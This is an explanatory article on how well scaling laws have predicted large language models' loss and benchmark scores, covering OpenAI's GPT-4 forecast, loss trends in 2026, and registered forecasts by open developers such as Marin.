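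Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) rechecked Meta's choice in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*. They read the individual losses off Meta's published plot and fitted the full formula for parameters and tokens instead of separate parabolas. By their fit, the parabola method overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60%. The best model would have had a little over 600 billion parameters and been trained on about 10 trillion tokens, close to the Chinchilla rule. Meta's smaller estimate may just reflect the fitting method, so it is poor evidence for the curvature.

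The parabola method goes wrong because the actual curve of loss against model size is usually lopsided, and the runs are seldom centered on its lowest point. If the runs drift further off center as compute rises, the fitted exponent changes too, and the error grows as the law is extrapolated further. When Czech and colleagues excluded compute budgets with off-center runs or nearly flat curves, the two methods gave almost the same answer.

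Czech and colleagues estimate that the mistake wasted 6.5% of Llama 3's compute, worth about $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million. Their estimates are higher for the Chinchilla data at about Gopher's budget, where they put the waste at 37.9% before filtering and 12.5% after. These figures compare one extrapolation with another from the same small runs. To find out which is right, someone would have to train a second model at Llama 3's scale on the same data.

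## How accurate was OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4, and what have closed labs shown since?

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI forecast the model's loss and its scores on programming problems. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that nearly all the forecasts were close to the actual results. The only public evidence is two plots on which the forecasts look accurate, because OpenAI never published a numerical error for the loss or the scores.

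### The loss forecast

OpenAI fitted this formula to smaller models that it had trained by the same method:

L(C) = aC^b + c

This is the usual power law with a floor, c, written here with a negative exponent b. The test text came from OpenAI's codebase, which was not in the training data. Private code is a good test because it is unlikely to have leaked into the training text from the web, but it also limits the forecast to one company's code.

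OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run started and used no partial results. The smaller models had used "at most 10,000x less compute", which could mean that even the largest of them used only a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It could also mean that the smallest used that little and the others came closer to GPT-4, in which case OpenAI might have extrapolated by a factor of only 10 or 100.

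The first reading is almost certainly right. OpenAI used the same wording, "at most 1,000x less compute", for the programming forecast, and its abstract says the smaller models used no more than 1/1,000th of GPT-4's compute. The abstract would be wrong if "at most" meant that no run used less than 1/1,000th.

OpenAI's forecast extrapolated a very long way, over a factor of 10,000 in compute. Meta extended its curve for Llama 3 by a factor of 3,800, and the Chinchilla forecast covered a factor of about 190. With an exponent of 0.15, a ten-thousandfold increase in compute reduces the reducible loss to a quarter of its initial value, and an error of 0.01 in the exponent changes the predicted reducible loss by about 10%. OpenAI wanted to know whether its training methods behaved the same way at every size, and a final loss well above the curve would have suggested a problem with the large run.

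### The HumanEval forecast

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python problems with tests that check whether a program works. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass the tests. OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate roughly followed a power law:

−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α·C^(−k)

Here E_P is the average over a set of problems P, and α and k are positive constants. Like loss, the left side is an average negative logarithm of a probability, but the probability is that of writing a whole program that works instead of predicting the correct token.

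As an invented example, suppose a small model has a penalty of 2.30, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 10%, and k is 0.174. A thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the penalty by 1,000^(−0.174), or about 0.30, which gives a penalty of 0.69 and a typical pass rate of 50%. If k were 0.159 or 0.189 instead, the forecast would be 46% or 54%.

The typical pass rate in this example is a geometric mean, which a few hard problems can lower a lot. A model that passes one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time has an ordinary average of 45.5% but a geometric mean of 9.5%. OpenAI's forecast was therefore of a different quantity from GPT-4's overall HumanEval score, which was 67.0%, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5.

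The method works only for problems that the small models can sometimes solve, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. OpenAI restricted the fit to problems that every model used in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest by how well the smaller models had done, into six difficulty buckets averaging about 25 problems each.

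This sorting was fair because it didn't use GPT-4's own results. But it excluded the problems that no small model could solve, which would have been the most interesting to forecast.

OpenAI registered the forecasts before training finished, using only information available before training began. It published a plot for only the third-easiest bucket, where it called the predictions very accurate. The forecasts for the other five buckets were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 scored lower than forecast.

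OpenAI did not explain the miss. One possible reason is that the formula has no term for failures that more compute can't fix, so it implies that pass rates approach 100% as compute grows. An ambiguous problem or a faulty test would keep the pass rate below that, and the gap would be clearest on easy problems, where the forecast is already close to 100%. The logarithm also magnifies small shortfalls there. If the forecast were 99% and the result 97%, the log pass rate would be about three times as far from zero as predicted.

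### A trend that reversed

OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict and gave Hindsight Neglect as an example. In this task, the model judges whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds and the outcome, and the correct answer depends only on the odds. The task came from a contest that collected problems on which larger models do worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

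A forecaster who extended the trend from earlier models would have wrongly predicted a poor score for GPT-4, and a tighter fit would have made them more confident in that prediction.

### What outsiders cannot check

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute, data and training method, so nobody outside the company can repeat the fit. OpenAI's plots set GPT-4's compute to 1, which shows what share of that compute each small run used but not the absolute amount.

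The size of the error is also unclear. The vertical axis of the loss plot covers much weaker models, so a miss of 1 or 2% would be hard to see. For GPT-3, a 2% miss in loss was equivalent to a difference of about 50% in compute. The forecast that OpenAI said had "high accuracy" could therefore have been excellent for planning a run but too rough for choosing between two training methods.

OpenAI also chose which forecasts to publish, and the public learned of them only with the results. OpenAI claimed only to have predicted "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance, and it may have made other forecasts that failed. To its credit, it disclosed the miss on the easiest bucket, but not how large it was. The test was unusually well designed, with a long extrapolation and predictions fixed in advance, but OpenAI reported the outcome vaguely.

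OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to register predictions for various abilities before training large models, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. Its large pretraining disclosure in November 2026 instead listed losses for models it had already trained, including GPT-4.5, which is larger than GPT-4. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4.5 had about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5. Checking whether a scaling law predicted GPT-4.5's loss would also require knowing the model's compute and the loss OpenAI expected beforehand.

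### The loss histories of late 2026

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the list in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) as part of a proposal that developers use loss to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. His measure, log-perplexity, is another name for loss in nats per token, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The figures are for base models, which have finished pretraining on large amounts of text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants.

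The losses in this table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the probability the model typically gives the correct token.

| Model or level | Loss (nats per token) | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
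| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

OpenAI measured the 0.91 figure on its "current main evaluation dataset", which may not be the code it used in 2023, so the figure can't be used as the number missing from the 2023 forecast.

The last row is a loose forecast, but it names no task or score, so it is too vague to check. Pachocki also linked earlier losses to particular abilities, but only after those abilities had appeared. According to *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), he wrote that useful step-by-step reasoning appeared at about GPT-4's loss, and transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics at losses below 0.8. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

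METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, plotted the losses of the 13 models by release date and fitted a line with one bend (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The plot includes one internal OpenAI model that METR did not use in the fit. METR now estimates that the decline became about four to ten times as fast, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

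The range is wide partly because the earlier decline was very uneven. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within about a year of each other. At the average rate of 0.022 a year, that drop would have taken more than three and a half years. After GPT-4, base models improved very little until GPT-5.2 in late 2025, apart from GPT-4.5. The 2026 rate is only about twice as fast as the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

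Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so one can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights.

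Kaplan also wrote that researchers can use loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, which suggests that Anthropic still relies on such forecasts. A curve of past losses does not show how accurate those forecasts are.

### Why loss against date does not test a scaling law

A scaling law predicts loss from compute, and a date is a poor substitute for compute. Developers change their algorithms and data from one model to the next, so two models with the same compute can have quite different losses. One can write this as

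L = E + A·(mC)^(−b)

where C is the compute and m is the efficiency of the training method relative to some reference method. If m is 2, the model reaches the loss that the reference method would need twice the compute to reach. A list of losses and dates gives L but neither m nor C, and many combinations of the two fit equally well.

Assuming an exponent of 0.15 and a floor of 0.5, the product mC would have to grow about 21-fold to bring GPT-4's 0.91 down to 0.76. OpenAI could have achieved this with 21 times the compute and the same methods, or with the same compute and methods 21 times as efficient. The floor is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. The factor is about 7 with a floor of 0.3 and about 80 with a floor of 0.6.

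Better methods could plausibly account for the whole fall. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more. Even a threefold gain each year would multiply efficiency by 27 in three years.

The flat stretch from 2023 to 2025 is just as ambiguous. It would count against a scaling law only if OpenAI had greatly increased the compute for its base models and their losses had not fallen. If OpenAI kept compute steady, or used better methods to make models cheaper instead of stronger, the law would predict a nearly flat line. GPT-4.5 was larger than GPT-4 and had a lower loss, which is a hint that the flat stretch doesn't count against the law.

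Raschka asked for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would be a clear improvement, but it would still combine 13 models that OpenAI trained with different methods over four years. A better test would forecast each model's result from small runs trained with the same method, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.

### Why did OpenAI's loss fall faster in 2026?

One explanation is that research sped up, perhaps because AI systems now do part of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. Experiments per active researcher reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably not grow as fast as these measures, and that its available compute had also grown significantly since 2025.

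AI agents probably did not start the decline, though they may well have contributed to the later models. At the start of 2026 the typical OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents, and total agent working time did not overtake human working time until June. The loss curve bends in February, and METR plotted models by release date, so pretraining finished even earlier. Human researchers could still have found better methods without agents.

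A second explanation is that OpenAI was catching up after a delay. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum post, gw (2026) argued that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated research to a large stock of unused compute. In support, gw cited OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, who described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's estimate, the strongest later model came five or six months after Spud, which leaves time for a large training run of three to four months.

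This account fits both the flat years and the sudden drop. METR's two rates add up to a fall of about 0.18 between GPT-4's release and November 2026, or roughly 0.05 a year. If the drop was mostly a backlog clearing, that average is a better guide to OpenAI's underlying progress than either rate alone. gw did not claim the account was certain, only that other explanations should have to beat it. Much of the evidence for it is indirect, since OpenAI has not published how much compute the models used.

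The bend could also come from how the loss was measured. GPT-4o splits text into tokens with a different vocabulary from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. If tokens in the new vocabulary were 5% longer on average, the loss per token would rise by 5% even if the model predicted the code equally well. At GPT-4's loss, that is an increase of 0.046, about two years of progress at the earlier rate. An uncorrected change like this would make progress in the middle years look slower than it was and exaggerate the contrast with 2026. It would not explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed vocabularies again.

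The philosopher Toby Ord also worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it had little held-out data. OpenAI tested all the models on the same fixed set, so some of the random error should cancel out in comparisons between them, but the results may still depend on the peculiarities of that sample.

Another possible distortion is that newer models train on more code, which could lower their loss on OpenAI's codebase without making them better at predicting text in general. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examined a related question by measuring the losses of 19 open-weight models on code, web text and a mix of other material, all from after the models' training data ended. The three losses were strongly correlated, and the results on how loss relates to capability hardly depended on which was used.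 This weakens the objection, but OpenAI may have changed its training mix more than these developers did.

METR found no abrupt jump in two indices of model capability, according to Techkoll, although one might expect a jump if pretraining had improved so abruptly. In a December 5 note, METR hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, so their scores can rise even when the base model's loss hardly changes.

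Other evidence also suggests that loss misses many gains in capability. Techkoll quotes Kaplan's observation that large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results, greatly increased capability but barely changed loss. In Ivanov's data, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose 6.9 points a year among models with the same loss, about half the rate at which the best open models improved overall. OpenAI's capability gains in the flat years could therefore have come mostly from later training, which would explain why the indices kept rising before 2026 and did not bend when the loss did.

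I would be surprised if a single cause explained the whole acceleration.

Others can check the catch-up account, which implies that the decline in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of research and spare compute. If research has instead sped up for good, the loss should keep falling at about the 2026 rate or faster.

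## How closely have open developers predicted the loss of their large models?

Open developers publish their models' weights, and often their data and code. In most of the forecasts they have reported with a numerical error, the final loss was within about 1% of the prediction. The predicted models usually used a few hundred times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The best documented of these forecasts missed by 0.2%. Outsiders can recalculate several of the results, which they can't do for GPT-4.

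### Cerebras-GPT

The chip company Cerebras released seven language models in March 2023, two weeks after GPT-4 came out. In *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), Dey, Gosal and colleagues trained models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters on the Pile, using Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. They published the curve they fitted to the results:

L(C) = (C / 5.984 × 10^22)^(−0.0737) + 0.5066

The loss is in nats per token and C is in FLOP. All seven models' losses are within about 1% of the curve, with a standard deviation of 0.66%. But the fit includes the 13-billion-parameter model, so the curve isn't a prediction of that model's loss.

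Leaving out the largest model gives a small held-out test. With the floor kept at 0.5066, a line fitted to the other six models predicts a loss of 1.587 for it. The measured loss was 1.572, so the prediction was 0.9% too high. The largest model used less than four times the compute of the next largest, but assuming no improvement between the two would still have given an error of 8%.

Cerebras also trained five of the smaller sizes with µP, a method that adjusts the learning rate (the size of each update) and the initial weights as a network gets wider. Settings tuned on a small model then remain close to the best ones for a larger model. The µP models' losses differed from their fitted curve by only 0.04%. Some of this improvement arises because a curve can fit five points more closely than seven. But the improvement is large enough to suggest that much of the original scatter came from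 settings that suited some sizes better than others.

### DeepSeek and the over-trained models

The Chinese company DeepSeek made a much longer extrapolation in *DeepSeek LLM* (2024). Its researchers chose eight compute budgets from 10^17 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, found the best split between model size and data at each, and fitted a curve to the resulting losses. The curve closely predicted the losses of two models with 7 billion and 67 billion parameters, each trained on 2 trillion tokens.

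DeepSeek described this as predicting models with 1,000 times the compute. By the usual estimate from parameters and tokens, the 67-billion-parameter run took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2,700 times the largest budget in the fit. The smaller model used about 280 times that budget. DeepSeek plotted the result in bits per byte without giving a percentage error, a weakness shared by OpenAI's plot for GPT-4. DeepSeek also published the forecast only together with the outcome.

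DeepSeek addressed two problems in the 2020 study. It measured model size by the operations needed per token, because estimates based on parameter counts could be off by up to 50% for small models. It also used separate fitted power laws to adjust the batch size and learning rate with scale.

Both of these cases used curves for compute-optimal models. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues extended the method to over-trained models in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (2024). Their formula adds the number of tokens per parameter, M:

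L(C, M) = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η))·C^(−η)

At a fixed compute, raising M, the ratio of training tokens to parameters, makes the model smaller and gives it more data. This increases the parameter term in the Chinchilla formula and reduces the token term. If the exponents for parameters and tokens are equal, the exponent on compute, η, is the same for every M. Over-training to a given M then raises the reducible loss by the same factor at every scale, so the curves for different values of M are parallel on logarithmic axes.

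The team tested this strong assumption well outside the fitted range. It trained 104 models but fitted the formula to only five small ones, the largest with 411 million parameters. Only one of the five, an 11-million-parameter model, was heavily over-trained. The formula then predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, about 640 tokens per parameter, to within 0.7%. It was equally accurate for a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Training each of these two larger models took roughly 300 times the compute used for the fit.

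### Delphi

Marin, the open project mentioned earlier for its registered forecast, took up forecasting after a troubled training run. Hall (2026) recalls in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the team launched a 32-billion-parameter model with improvised settings on borrowed, interruptible chips. The loss began to spike, and the team had to change the model's design partway through. Small runs with the original design could have done little to predict the final loss of a run that changed design midway.

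Delphi, the set of models Marin published in May 2026, replaced improvisation with a recipe that turns a compute budget into a complete training configuration. According to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), 81 of its 88 runs cover seven budgets from 3.28 × 10^18 to 3.64 × 10^20 FLOP, with models of different sizes at each budget. The other seven runs are larger and were not used in the fit. *Meta Models* (2026) reports that three of them used 10^21 FLOP, three used 10^22, and one used 10^23.

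The registered forecast was for the last of these, which Marin lists at 24.96 billion parameters and 628 billion tokens, or about 25 tokens per parameter. The forecast came within 0.2% of the model's final loss. On the example curve used earlier, an error of that size corresponds to about 9% of the compute.

Marin says its forecast extrapolated over a 300-fold increase in compute. The factor is 275 using the exact compute of the largest fitted budget and 333 using the rounded figure. The model card also says the forecast used 300 times less compute than the target run, but that is roughly true only of a single run at the largest budget. The fit included 80 other runs, so the full set used a noticeable amount of compute, although still much less than training the large model twice.

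### What Marin had to fix first

Every Delphi model has the same basic design, the same vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and the same mixture of web pages, code and mathematics. Keeping these constant is fairly easy, but adjusting the training settings correctly for larger runs is harder, because the best settings for a small run are usually wrong for a large one.

The learning rate is the clearest example. A long run needs smaller updates than a short one, and Delphi's recipe multiplies the learning rate by

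(T₀ / T)^0.3

where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. According to marin-community, one of the models at the largest fitted budget trained on only 7 billion tokens. The correction multiplies its learning rate by 0.74. For the 628-billion-token run, the factor is 0.19. If Marin had kept the small run's factor, the updates in the large run would have been almost four times too big by this rule, and the final loss would probably have been above the curve.

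Delphi's warmup always takes the first 10% of a run, and the learning rate falls to zero over the last 20%. This avoids the fixed-length warmup that distorted the 2020 study, and it makes a small run more like a scaled-down version of the large one.

Marin also removed weight decay, a normal part of training algorithms that steadily pulls the parameters toward zero. Its best strength can depend on the length of the run, so developers would otherwise have to guess it at a scale where nobody has trained. Delphi uses an algorithm called AdamH, which holds the overall size of each main weight matrix at its starting value and so makes weight decay unnecessary.

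The particle-physics paper *Predict before you train* tested several learning rates and random starting points for each of 136 combinations of compute budget and model size. For each combination, it kept the run with the lowest loss. This tunes the small runs well, but the large run is too expensive to repeat, so someone still has to choose its settings without such a search.

These precautions remove differences between the small and large runs that have nothing to do with scale, but they don't prove that a curve will continue. A loss forecast often also depends on a forecast of the right settings for the large model, as with DeepSeek's power laws and Marin's token correction. If those settings are wrong, the large model's loss will miss the forecast even if the loss curve is sound.

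### How much of the 0.2% was luck?

The 0.2% figure comes from one of the seven large Delphi runs. *Meta Models* puts the average error of Marin's forecast over all seven at 0.0182 nats, or 0.6 to 0.9% if the losses were between 2 and 3 nats.

The forecast was less accurate on average for the six nearer runs than for the largest one, even though errors normally grow with distance from the fitted range and these six were only about 3 or 30 times beyond it. The simplest explanation is that the forecast for the largest run was partly lucky, and that an error of under 1%, which is still very good, is a better guide to the method's usual accuracy.

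The choice of formula made a much larger difference. *Meta Models* fitted a standard Chinchilla formula to the same 81 small runs, and its predictions for the seven large runs were off by 0.149 nats on average, about eight times the error of Marin's forecast. One likely reason is that the formula has to fit every small run at once, including very unbalanced ones such as a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on 7 billion tokens. Fitting those runs can make the formula less accurate near the best split between parameters and tokens, where all the large runs were meant to be.

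*Meta Models* also tested a machine-learning method that learns corrections to the Chinchilla formula. The method's average error on the seven runs was 0.0093 nats, half that of Marin's forecast, but most of those runs were closer to the fitted range. At 10^23 FLOP it missed by 0.032 nats, which is more than 1% if the loss was below 3. Marin's forecast was more accurate for that run, which mattered most. The method's developers also had the results available when they designed their test, while Marin made its forecast without them.

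In the same experiment, a check inside the fitted range understated the error beyond it. The method's average error was 0.0044 nats when it predicted the loss at each small budget from the others, but its error on the largest run was seven times that.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) refitted Delphi's curves to only the smallest models and found that the predicted bits per byte became inaccurate when enough of the larger ones were left out. Marin's forecasts of benchmark scores start from bits per byte and similar measures, so even small errors in those measures can make the forecasts unreliable.

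### Marin's 129B run, which beat its forecast

Marin's next large test was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network. It had 129 billion parameters but used only 16 billion for any one token, and it trained on a trillion tokens with about 10^23 FLOP. Before launch, Marin registered a predicted final loss of 2.252 (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The actual loss was lower, and Hall puts it within 1% of the prediction, which means it was between about 2.23 and 2.252.

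A loss lower than predicted is still a forecasting error, even though it benefits the model's users, because developers use the forecast to estimate how much compute a given result will take. Suppose the forecast was 2.252 and the model finished at 2.23. On a curve with a floor of 1.7 and an exponent of 0.15, lowering the loss from 2.252 to 2.23 takes about 30% more compute. A developer who needed a loss of 2.23 and trusted the forecast would have used that extra compute unnecessarily.

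Errors in this direction also affect comparisons between methods. Hall reports that the new recipe was 6.7 times as efficient as Delphi's when measured by arithmetic, and 3.6 times as efficient on the chips Marin used. If the 6.7 refers to the final loss, a Delphi model would have needed about 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP to match the new one. Marin never trained a Delphi model with that much compute, so the comparison extends the Delphi curve past its last measured point. A 1% error in the curve there would change the estimate from 6.7 to roughly 5 or 9.

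Developers also have an incentive to set cautious forecasts, which are easier to beat. A series of losses lower than predicted may therefore just mean that the forecasts were too pessimistic. Good forecasts should be too high about as often as they are too low. The usual score, absolute error, treats losses 1% below and 1% above the prediction as equally bad.

Marin followed this with Snowball, which has 67 billion parameters, 2 billion active for each token, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that both mixture-of-experts runs came within 1% of their targets. Snowball's training text contained more code, which is easier to predict, so its loss can't be compared directly with that of the 129-billion-parameter model.

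### The cases side by side

The table gives the compute of the largest run in each fit, if known. For *Predict before you train*, it shows the worst of the five errors.

| Target | Largest fitted run (FLOP) | Distance | Predicted quantity | Error | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT, 13B | 6.3 × 10^21 | 3.7× | Loss on the Pile | 0.9% | Held-out test, recalculated from published losses |
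| DeepSeek LLM, 67B | 3 × 10^20 | about 2,700× | Bits per byte on validation text | Small on a plot | Published with the result |
| Gadre and colleagues, 1.4B and 6.9B | 2 × 10^19 | about 300× | Loss on C4 (web text) | 0.7% for each | Held-out test |
| Marin's Delphi, 25B | 3.6 × 10^20 | 275× | Loss on Paloma (text from many sources) | 0.2% | Registered forecast |
| Marin's 129B mixture of experts | – | – | Final loss | Under 1%, forecast too high | Registered forecast |
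| *Predict before you train*, five models | 3 × 10^18 | up to 113× | Loss on particle-physics data | 0.66% at worst | Models trained after the fit |

The errors in the table don't grow with the length of the extrapolation. The shortest extrapolation has the largest error, probably because Cerebras had only a handful of models in that series and no rule for adjusting their settings. Within this range, careful control of the small runs seems to matter more than whether the target is 100 or 300 times larger.

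### Why are these errors smaller than 4%?

All the numerical errors in the table are well below the 4% that Choshen and colleagues considered about the best one can usually expect. Their estimate comes from a much broader sample of 485 models, with 1.9 million measurements of loss and other scores according to MIT News. But they collected models that other people had already trained, mostly for purposes other than testing a scaling law.

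They write that a scaling law usually needs models that differ only in size and amount of training data, but published families often don't meet this condition. A developer may adjust the learning rate by hand for one size, or fix a fault before training the next. The collection also averages only about a dozen models per family, compared with the 81 small runs used for Delphi.

Random variation between runs also seems to be smaller in Delphi than the 3.5% that Choshen and colleagues cited. Delphi has three runs with different random starts at 10^21 FLOP and three more at 10^22. In *Meta Models*, the correction method predicted each group with an average error of 0.005 or 0.006 nats. The method uses only the configuration, so it should make the same prediction for runs that share one. The three losses in each group therefore differed by at most about 0.02 nats, which is 1% or less for any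 loss above 2.

The 4% figure is a reasonable expectation for someone who downloads an existing family of models and extends its curve, but it is too pessimistic for a developer who designs the small runs as a forecasting experiment. Choshen and colleagues also found that, other things being equal, models close in size to the target give the best estimates, so a developer who can train one more fairly large model should probably add it to the fit.

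### The forecasts nobody publishes

The cases in the table are a small and unrepresentative part of all large training runs. Developers release many large models each year, but only a few have published a predicted loss next to a measured one. Nobody seems to have counted how many technical reports leave out a loss forecast. Some developers may never have made one, while others may have made an inaccurate forecast and not reported it.

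Even a mild preference for publishing successes can make forecasts look much better than they are. Suppose that the errors of all forecasts are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 3%, and that developers publish only the forecasts that miss by less than 1%. They would publish about a quarter of them. The median absolute error would be 0.5% for the published forecasts and 2% for all forecasts, so forecasting would look four times as accurate as it is.

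The cases missing from the table can be the difficult ones. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model, which had improvised settings and loss spikes, is not in the table because Hall mentions no forecast for it. The Marin runs in the table came after the team had learned to make training predictable. They are useful evidence about the new recipe, but little evidence about what happens to developers who have not yet gone through the same process.

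Registration solves part of this problem, because Marin can't quietly drop a forecast it has already posted if the run goes badly. Three of its large runs have reported results within 1% of the target. That is encouraging, but three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37% at the 95% confidence level. The runs are also not really independent tests, because the same team did all three and carried lessons from each to the next.

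The registered forecasts are still subject to selection, because they cover designs chosen partly for being easy to forecast. Dial writes that a forecast means something only if the team launches a design it is confident will scale predictably. For its largest run, Marin preferred to stay close to designs that had already behaved well, and it required a bigger advantage from an unfamiliar component before including it. This is sensible engineering, especially with a fixed deadline, but a developer who adopts a new design for its performance should expect larger forecast errors.

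Held-out tests leave more room for selection because the researcher can also choose how to treat the small runs. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, the trimmed version of the power law missed the larger Chinchilla models by 1.34%, compared with about 1.9% without trimming.

### A forecast that was hard to fail

Marin's largest model so far has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token. It finished training on 18 trillion tokens on November 5, 2026. By the usual estimate, training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, 25 times as much as the largest Delphi model. Marin had registered a prediction of the model's loss on Paloma, based on runs 300 times smaller. In early September, Hall described the run as almost boring and in line with the predictions.

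But *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), from Open Athena, the nonprofit that employs Marin's engineers, called the prediction a lower bound on performance because the team intended to keep improving the model during training. Under that description, any result better than the forecast counts as a success, no matter how large the error.

Dial lists several changes to the run: an updated data mixture, a planned second phase of data, and two extensions of the context length, from 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then to 65,000. Because of these changes, the final loss can't show by itself how well the original curve extrapolated. A loss below the forecast could come from better data. Even if the loss matched the forecast exactly, the curve could have been too optimistic and a change to the run could have made up the difference.

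The early part of the run is more useful. Marin publishes its training logs, so outsiders can compare the loss just before the first change to the data with the losses of the small runs at the same fraction of their training.

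## Can benchmark scores be predicted from small runs?

Developers have used small runs to predict some benchmark scores to within two percentage points, but the same method has been off by about seven points on similar benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually scored by accuracy, the share a model gets right.

Accuracy is harder to extrapolate than loss because small models often score no better than chance. A model that guesses on a four-choice test gets about 25%. A slightly better model may give the correct answers more probability but still choose the wrong ones, so its score doesn't change. According to marin-community, the Delphi models' accuracy stays near chance below about 10^21 FLOP, even while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

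### The two-step forecast

The usual remedy is to predict the model's loss on only the correct answers to the benchmark's questions, then convert that loss into a score. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) calculate this task loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. They fit the Chinchilla formula to the task loss to predict it from a model's parameter count and number of training tokens.

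The second step is an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy:

Acc(L) = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the distance from b to the top of the curve, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint, and k sets the steepness. Accuracy stays near b while the loss is high, climbs quickly around L₀, and levels off near a + b.

In this invented example, a four-choice benchmark has b = 25%, a = 75%, L₀ = 0.80 bits per byte and k = 10. The task loss follows a power law in compute with a floor of 0.50 and an exponent of 0.15, and the largest small run uses 10^21 FLOP. The last column gives the score if the real loss is 3% above the forecast.

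| Training compute (FLOP) | Task loss | Accuracy | Accuracy if loss is 3% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 (largest small run) | 1.10 | 28.6% | 27.6% |
| 10^23 | 0.80 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 10^25 | 0.65 | 86.3% | 84.0% |

The same 3% error changes the predicted accuracy by one point near the bottom of the curve, 4.5 points in the middle and 2.3 points further up. At the midpoint the slope is ak/4, or about 1.9 points of accuracy for every 0.01 of loss. A benchmark with k = 20 would have twice that slope.

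The second step can also go wrong when the predicted loss is exactly right. If all the small runs score near chance, they show only the lower tail of the curve, where accuracy is roughly b + a·e^(kL₀)·e^(−kL). The runs then determine the product a·e^(kL₀), but not a and L₀ separately. A curve that levels off at 62.5%, with its midpoint at 0.87, gives the 10^21 run a score of 28.4% instead of 28.6%, a difference too small to detect in noisy data. For the 10^23 run, it gives 50% instead of 62.5%. To choose between such curves, a forecaster must either assume where accuracy levels off or have scores from stronger models.

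### Llama 3 on ARC Challenge

Meta forecast Llama 3 405B's score on ARC Challenge, a set of difficult grade-school science questions, in two steps. It first fitted a straight line relating training compute to the best models' loss on the correct answers, using the models it had trained to choose the 405B model's size. Those models had 40 million to 16 billion parameters and were trained with up to 10^22 FLOP. To convert loss into a score, Meta also used its older, stronger Llama 2 models.

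The first step extrapolated by a factor of 3,800 in compute, but the second extrapolated much less far because of the older models. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Llama 3 405B used only about 45 times as much compute.

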